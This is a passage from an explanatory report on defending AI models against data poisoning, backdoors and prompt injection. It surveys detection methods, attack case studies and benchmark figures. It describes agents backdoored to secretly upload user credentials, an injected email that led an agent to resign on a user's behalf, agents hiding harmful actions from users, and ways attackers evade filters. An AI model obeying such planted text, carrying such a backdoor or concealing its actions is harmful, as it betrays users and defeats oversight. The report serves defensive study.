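| Email worm | Email | Mail held by the test assistants | Replies containing the malicious text | None if the assistant replies automatically | Not a flaw in a released product | Laboratory only |

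## Finding poisoned data and backdoored models

After an attack like ZombieAgent, an investigator can look for the email that carried it. Poisoned models are harder to investigate because there is no similar place to start. The training set may contain hundreds of millions of documents, nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weights, and the planted behaviour may never have appeared. The developer can search the training data or examine the finished model. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub can often only examine the model, because many publishers release the weights without the data.

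### Filtering text by quality

The data filters that need the least compute score how natural a text looks, often by its perplexity under a small language model. They rely on poisoned text reading badly. Such a filter would probably catch the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues but miss the declarations that Hu and colleagues used to plant a harmful command, because those were ordinary technical prose.

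Filters that work on single words have a similar weakness. ONION, for example, deletes words that raise a text's perplexity. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, tested it on small text classifiers with a poison rate of 20%. These are average attack success rates over three datasets:

| Trigger | No defence | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93% | 12% |
| Short sentence | Nearly 100% | 88% |
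| Biblical style | 85% | 82% |
| Sentence structure | 95% | 94% |

Deleting the odd word removes a single-word trigger. A trigger based on style or sentence structure is spread through the whole text, so no single word reveals it.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a developer had a much better filter, which caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would produce:

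- Hits: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248
- False alarms: 199,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 200,000
- Share of flagged documents that are poisoned: 248 / 200,248 ≈ 0.12%, or about one in 800

Checking the flagged documents at one minute each would take more than 3,300 hours, and the reviewer might still not recognise a well-written poisoned document. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 800,000 clean documents.

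The developer could instead delete every flagged document without reading it. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. The base-rate problem therefore mainly stops a developer from learning whether anyone attacked, and how. It interferes less with removing the poison, unless the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of useful text, such as technical documentation.

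The 99% catch rate in the example is doubtful, because nobody can measure how well a filter catches poison of a kind nobody has seen. An attacker who knows the catch rate can also plant more documents to compensate. To leave 250 in the corpus, the attacker would need to plant 625 against a filter that catches 60% and 25,000 against one that catches 99%. Even a mediocre filter means the attacker has to plant more documents, unless the attacker can write text that passes it every time.

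### Looking for outliers

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed looking at how a model processes each training example instead of how the example reads. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Each example then gets an outlier score:

score(*i*) = ((*h*ᵢ − *μ*) · *v*)²

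Here *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for example *i*, *μ* is the average over all examples with the same label, and *v* is the direction in which the activations vary most. The score is the squared distance between *h*ᵢ and *μ* along *v*. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains the model again.

For example, a set of 100 pictures labelled "dog" might contain five poisoned ones. If the clean pictures lie at −0.5 along *v* and the poisoned ones at 9.5, the average is zero. Each picture's score is the square of its position, so the clean pictures score 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90.

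This works only if the poison causes much of the variation. A fraction *π* of examples at distance *d* from the rest adds *π*(1 − *π*)*d*² to the variance in that direction. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, which would stand out if the variance in other directions were about 1. If 250 documents among 200 million were equally far from the rest, they would add only about 0.0001. The direction *v* would then reflect some ordinary difference, such as that between code and prose, and the poisoned documents would not score unusually high.

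Pretraining text also has no labels to group it by, so the method suits a small labelled fine-tuning set much better than a web corpus.

### Tracing an output to its source

Influence functions work backwards from something the model has produced. Koh and Liang introduced them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The influence of a training example *z* on an output *y* is approximately:

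influence(*z*, *y*) ≈ −∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its gradient, and *H* is a matrix describing how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. The result estimates how the loss on *y* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training. A strongly negative value means *z* made the output more likely.

For a model with 13 billion weights, *H* has about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, far too many to compute, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied one such approximation to models with up to 52 billion weights. They still needed a gradient for every training document they scored, so a developer would normally narrow down the candidates with a text search first.

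The formula assumes a small change to a model whose training has settled, which is only roughly true of large language models. It can also understate the effect of each document in a group attack. If 250 documents planted a behaviour together, removing any one of them might change almost nothing, so the investigator would have to add up the scores of documents that look related.

The biggest limitation is that someone must first notice a bad output. If a doctor reports that a model recommends a dangerous dose, influence functions may help find the articles responsible, but they can't help with a backdoor that has never been triggered.

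### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the data may be useless when another model generated it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that broke the required number format, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way, and traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

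The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount *Δ* from the shared starting point, and let *J* describe how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *JΔ*. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, using squared error, moves its weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is the learning rate. The agreement between the student's movement and the teacher's is:

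*Δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*) = *η*|*JΔ*|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so under this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a single small step, but real fine-tuning takes many.

An attacker could exploit this by publishing harmless-looking generated data for people who fine-tune a popular open model. Poisoning a closed model this way would be harder, because the attacker would need a teacher model built from the same base model. The developer's best protection is to record which model generated each dataset and what that model was built from.

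### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testing the finished model avoids having to inspect its training data, but standard tests don't contain the trigger, so the tester would have to find it first.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token strings. Testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that a trigger can also be a particular tool, a set of permissions or something built up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore reveals little about how it would behave inside an agent.

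### Scanning a model for its trigger

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with fine-tuned backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger, and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. **Leak the data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often with text it memorised in fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
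2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger, described below. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. **Test the candidates.** It compares the model's answers to other questions with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

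The first sign is in the model's attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to one another, while the tokens of the question pay them little attention. The second is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

entropy = −sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all possible tokens, where *p* is a token's probability

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces the same sentence causes this kind of drop. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely.

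The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

#### What the reported figures cover

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced one fixed sentence, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It missed the other five because it either did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. It also flagged five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In one of those, it found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

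These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. The 41 models came from several families and were fine-tuned in different ways, but all had the same trigger and the same planted sentence. The final test also depended on the type of backdoor. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that counts security flaws. The scanner finds candidates without knowing what the attacker planted, but someone still has to choose a measure that would detect the change.

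Zero false alarms among 13 models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. This matters for a public hub because of the base-rate problem. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, scanning 10,000 models would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one correct detection. Checking 100 flagged models would still be feasible, and the scanner supplies a suspected trigger for each.

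Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some types of trigger, such as those developers plant to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

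### Reading a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They recorded activations for pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The difference between the average activations for the two sides gives a direction *w*, and the probe scores any new input by *w* · *h*, where *h* is the model's activations on that input.

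*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an AUROC above 99% for these probes, meaning that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scores higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. This is impressive because the researchers did not need the trigger to build the probes. However, the probes can give a warning only when the input contains a trigger. They could monitor a model in use, but checking one beforehand would require prompts that set off the backdoor, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic.

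#### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September, use a second model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts, minimising the sum over prompts and layers of:

|*h*_clean(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)|²

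The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing, but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produce large differences, so the tester may find a clue even if no prompt contains the trigger.

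The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Across eight backdoored models, one version of the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. They also report that an attacker who trained the suspect model to stay close to the clean model could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

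The researchers had included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That assumption is more plausible for a trigger about a popular novel than for an arbitrary string, and the sleeper agent with a string trigger scored only 0.34. Even a clean model's ranking has a top ten, so someone has to judge whether those prompts suggest a backdoor. The method also requires a clean model, which is hard to guarantee if an attacker poisoned data that many developers use.

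#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active "features" out of thousands, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared two ways of using sparse autoencoders to find a backdoor that made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code. The first analysed the original and fine-tuned models' activations side by side and failed almost completely. The second analysed the difference between the two sets of activations, and its best feature was active on a quarter of the inputs with the trigger and on no others (25% recall and 100% precision).

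The low recall comes from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which was 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, the highest possible recall was 125 / 500 = 25%. The difference method reached that maximum, and its true recall may be much higher.

Other choices made the task easier than a real search. Kumar used the trigger to pick the best of thousands of features, but a defender would not know the trigger. The method also needs the original model for comparison, and 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The experiment supports looking at differences between models, but it did not produce a working detector.

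### Four tests on a backdoored agent

*SilentCall* shows how much the choice of test depends on what the defender can see. Its agents behaved normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, they added a command that uploaded the user's credentials whenever they did a task, and they never mentioned it in their replies. The researchers tried four ways to detect this:

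| Test | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that checks each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call appeared without the trigger on 2% to 4% of prompts, and never in clean models |
| Comparing weights with the original model | The original model and the training recipe | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones |
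| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained the same way | No reliable difference |

Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If a model has only two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns odds of 1 in 10,000 into odds of 1 in 100, because the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A higher temperature can therefore make a model produce a call that almost never appears without its trigger. If each prompt had a 2% chance of producing the call, 150 prompts would give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The test worked because the researchers knew what the call looked like. A defender who didn't would have to pick it out from the other strange outputs that high temperatures produce.

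The monitor has the lowest requirements. A small classifier screens every call, and a larger model checks the most suspicious ones against the conversation. The monitor would raise about 17 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate calls, which is tolerable if it can ask a person to decide. Its perfect catch rate comes from a single command repeated in different conversations, so its performance against other commands is unknown.

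The weight comparison is less practical because the defender must train a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model, and a malicious publisher has a reason to misstate that recipe.

### From test backdoors to unknown ones

The researchers in these studies generally knew what had been planted, often because they had planted it themselves, so they could check each method's results. But they also tended to use backdoors that were easy to install and measure. Most of the backdoors came from fine-tuning on a high share of poisoned examples, which probably makes a model memorise those examples more strongly and changes its activations more.

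Some evidence already suggests that such results don't carry over well. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's leakage technique on one of their own backdoored models, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the harmful action and tried to work out which situation triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, but it too starts from a model known to be poisoned.

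Microsoft's scanner could have even more trouble finding backdoors planted during pretraining. Its first step uses chat markers to draw out fine-tuning examples, and a poisoned web page has no such markers. The model may also have seen the page only once among hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody seems to have published a test of the scanner on a model backdoored during pretraining.

#### Gaperon

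Gaperon, a family of open English and French models, would be a good candidate for that test because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A certain sequence of Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. Outsiders can therefore study a pretraining backdoor in a full-scale model without building a dangerous one.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version, where it works about 99% of the time. The early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at its last position, and the final layer turns that signal into French. In the layers between, probes trained to tell French from English classified the text as English, even though removing the signal there would have stopped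 the switch. A defender using such probes on those layers would not have detected the coming switch.

Recognising the trigger also turned out to be a different problem from controlling the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon and found features that identified the triggers almost perfectly. Switching off many of those features barely affected which language the model wrote in. The best results came from features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Switching off a selected set of these, in an autoencoder trained on extra examples of the trigger, cut the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points. The German trigger was nearly as easy to detect, but the researchers could hardly control its effect.

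Both studies relied on knowing the trigger, so they don't show that anyone could have found it. Gaperon's backdoor may also be stronger than one an outsider could plant. Examples containing the trigger made up roughly 0.02% of the pretraining mixture, over 100 times the poison rate in the largest model backdoored with 250 documents. Apertus, a second open model family, had a similar trigger in only 50 conversations, each repeated twice. Antoun and colleagues could not reliably activate the backdoor in early tests, and they suggest that there were too few examples. This fits the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents were not enough, although the two backdoors and training sets differ.

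### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, in two results with different assumptions, that a backdoor can be infeasible to find. It considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants a model to decide on loan applications. The company can build in a backdoor that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application.

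The first method works on any classifier, but only against a customer who can run the model but not look inside it. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If some small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest, the model changes its decision. As long as nobody can forge signatures, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

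The second result holds even if the customer has the weights and the training data. The company trains honestly on that data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one would then require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two simple kinds of network built on random features, and extending it to a modern language model is an open problem.

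The customer has some defences that don't rely on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the training correctly, though such proofs still take much more computation than the training itself.

Neither result has much bearing on an attacker who can only put documents on the web, because that attacker doesn't write the model's code, adjust its weights or choose its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. That evidence is reasonable for a classifier with a few percent of its training examples poisoned, but weak for a web corpus, where the method would have almost nothing to measure.

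Kaneko (2026) argues more directly, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that if an attacker can teach a model to recognise a trigger through labelled examples alone, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule for recognising it. The copy is as accurate as the backdoor itself, so if the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and misfires on 1% of others, the copy's overall error is at most 5%. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

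The proof requires the defender to have the model's weights and a representative set of inputs labeled by whether they contain the trigger. An investigator might collect such inputs after an attack, but a developer checking a new model has none. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from discovering that a backdoor exists. No theorem yet shows whether a developer can always find a backdoor created by poisoned data alone before an attacker uses it.

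## Detecting injected instructions and limiting what they can do

Injected instructions must enter the model's context before the model can act on them, so software can scan all the text first. Developers looking for a backdoor don't have this advantage. But software can't easily distinguish the attacker's text from everyone else's, and it usually has to finish the check while the user is waiting.

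### Why detection is hard while the assistant is running

A filter can block familiar phrases, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, NCSC technical director David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

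An attacker can also make the instruction sound like ordinary business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a con artist wins cooperation with a plausible story. Its example is a routine-looking email about a restructuring, apparently the one from ShadowLeak. OpenAI says the email worked 50% of the time with one particular user request, whereas Radware reported 100%. To recognise the email as an attack, a filter would need evidence that the meeting it mentions never happened. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's defences in much the same way.

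Planted text can also sit unread until a user's request leads the assistant to it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attack found by a model that OpenAI trained to attack its own browser agent. The model planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. A filter that checks mail on arrival can't use the request that will later retrieve a message to help judge it. Checking at retrieval makes the request available to the filter but adds a delay whenever the assistant reads something.

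The victim of an attack may have no evidence of it. ShadowLeak sent its data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network logs did not record the transfer. David C advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may be visible. However, an attacker who rehearses on a private account, as Zenity's researchers did with Comet, leaves no failed attempts in the victim's logs.

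The user normally sees only the assistant's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent did something harmful and its answer gave no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its answer also passed the concealment test. Many agents let users inspect a list of every tool call, but the researchers consider these lists too long and complex for people to check effectively.

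### Input classifiers and other detectors

The most common detector is a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. Software then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan search results, web pages, emails and files before this content reaches the part of Gemini that plans its actions.

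Classifiers are usually much smaller than the model they protect, to keep them fast and cheap to run. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the small model can't solve but the large one can. A classifier as capable as the main model would remove this weakness, but it would make answers slower and more expensive.

A classifier also has to suit the setting where the attack occurs. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 long agent tasks and 56 attack scenarios, found that classifiers built for chat conversations did poorly on instructions embedded in an agent's environment.

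Blocking suspicious content can disrupt the user's work whether or not the classifier is right. If an assistant reads 200 messages a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, the user loses two genuine messages a day. If an attacker has added an instruction to a document the agent needs, discarding the document stops both the attack and the task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of this problem in which an agent protected by the detector PromptGuard finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time under one attack. An attacker who only wants to disrupt an assistant could therefore do so by planting instructions that the detector catches.

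Another kind of detector looks at what the agent does. *MINE* (2026) describes MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the user asked for a summary and the agent sends an email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from something the agent read. The second run takes extra compute, but the method doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

MELON should work less well when the attacker changes a detail of an action the user wanted. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the attacker has altered the account number, the payment itself still comes from the user's request. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested such attacks on five open models. On web pages, they succeeded 81% to 100% of the time without a defence, and none of the defences that intervened while the model ran fixed this weakness. Only SecAlign, which retrains the model, did.

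### Marking untrusted text

Instead of blocking outside text, a developer can mark it so that the model knows where it came from. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft named this "spotlighting" in 2024 and tested three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout it, for example between all the words.
- **Encoding** converts it to another representation, which the model has to decode as it reads.

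In each version of spotlighting, the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting is the weakest, since an attacker who learns the marker can imitate it and appear to end the untrusted passage early. Encoding makes the difference between trusted and untrusted text much clearer, but it works only if the model can decode reliably. In the researchers' tests on GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%.

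The markers don't prevent the model from obeying the text. David C sees detectors, spotlighting and instruction training as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. A warning in the system prompt can still help a good deal. It was the most effective single defence *INFUSE* tested, although its effect on ordinary tasks varied between models.

### Training models to rank instructions

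Developers can also train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) ranks the system prompt first, then the user's message, then material such as web pages and tool results. The OpenAI team trained a model on examples where these sources conflicted and the correct answer followed the higher-ranked one.

SecAlign applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to such conflicts. Each training prompt *x* contains a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. The preferred answer, *y*_user, does what the user asked, and the rejected one, *y*_injected, obeys the document. Training raises this quantity:

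ln [*π*(*y*_user|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*_user|*x*)] − ln [*π*(*y*_injected|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*_injected|*x*)]

Here *π* is the probability the model gives to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this training. If training doubles the probability of the user's answer and halves the probability of the attacker's, the quantity rises from 0 to ln 2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 1.39.

Ranking instructions by source works best when the sources clearly conflict. A user who writes "deal with the requests in my inbox" has told the agent to act on requests from strangers, and the agent can't tell from the ranking which ones the user would approve. OpenAI advises users to avoid such broad instructions for this reason.

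The training examples also need variety. Help Net Security describes a test in which two automated tools attacked the small model Qwen3-4B, producing 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately and tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where it had been weak. At worst, the model failed on 19 of the 40 tasks after training on the larger collection and on 11 after training on the smaller one, probably because both tools tended to reuse a few tricks in new words. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested.

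They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

*PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that twelve published defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks did much worse against attackers who adapted. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector with a 10% better benchmark score is typically no harder to evade in practice. The defences that keep working tend to rely on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

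### Current success rates

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares models on attacks collected in a red-teaming competition, where people try to break a system so its developer can fix it. It reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
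| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison of its own products with its rivals', so an outside check is useful. The security company Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind the two Gemini models.

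The system card also covers attackers who revise their attempts. This table shows results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With added safeguards |
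|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 200 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes that inspect content before the model acts on it. In the browser, a classifier also checks the model's proposed actions. Browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 alone and in none with the safeguards on.

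Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better. But real attackers rarely know the exact task or get 200 tries unnoticed.

These detailed figures are unusual. VentureBeat's comparison found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and that Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

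Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that tested 13 models, mostly from 2025. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the researchers treat the results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. However, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer also passed a test, so the rates for harmful actions alone are higher. About 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that test, so it took the harmful action in about 0.5 / 0.24 ≈ 2% of attempts.

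More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who finds a way past the strongest model may need little extra work to get past the others.

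### What repeated attempts do to a small success rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would let at least one of 100 through with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Published results allow this formula to be compared with practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for Opus 4.5, and the other figures come from Anthropic's system card.

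| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula overestimates every time because successes cluster on certain tasks, much as they clustered on certain prompts for Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, while 100 attempts at the weak task almost always produce one. Similarly, sending one email to 100 employees who use the same assistant is closer to one attempt than to 100, apart from differences in what the employees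 ask and chance variation in the model's answers.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran campaigns of 500 rounds in which the attacker typed directly to the model. The strongest defences that relied on a model withstood 247 to 277 rounds before collapsing. They would have looked secure in a 200-round test.

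### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who assume that some injections will succeed can limit the damage. One test is whether an assistant has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents data theft.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). During one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

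- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise, for example by approving actions. An assistant that reads mail from anyone (A) in a private mailbox (B) could draft replies but would need approval to send them (C). A company could instead limit the assistant to mail from known senders and let it reply without approval, provided nobody had taken over those senders' accounts.

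Meta's third property includes making changes, so the rule covers actions the trifecta leaves out, such as opening a window through a smart-home system. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public bug reports and edits code could add a flaw to that code, even with no access to private data. Memory also weakens the boundary between sessions, because a note planted in one session can bring untrusted text into a later one that appears to have none.

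The rule also requires the developer to know every way an agent can send data out. Microsoft repeatedly missed such routes in Copilot, so a developer might wrongly believe that an agent lacked property C.

David C recommends a stricter principle from a discussion on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The Record reports that the person who proposed the idea acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

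### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL is designed to keep more of the agent's usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. One model plans without ever reading untrusted text, which is left to a second model that can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

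Suppose a user writes, "Send Lena the report she asks for in her latest email."

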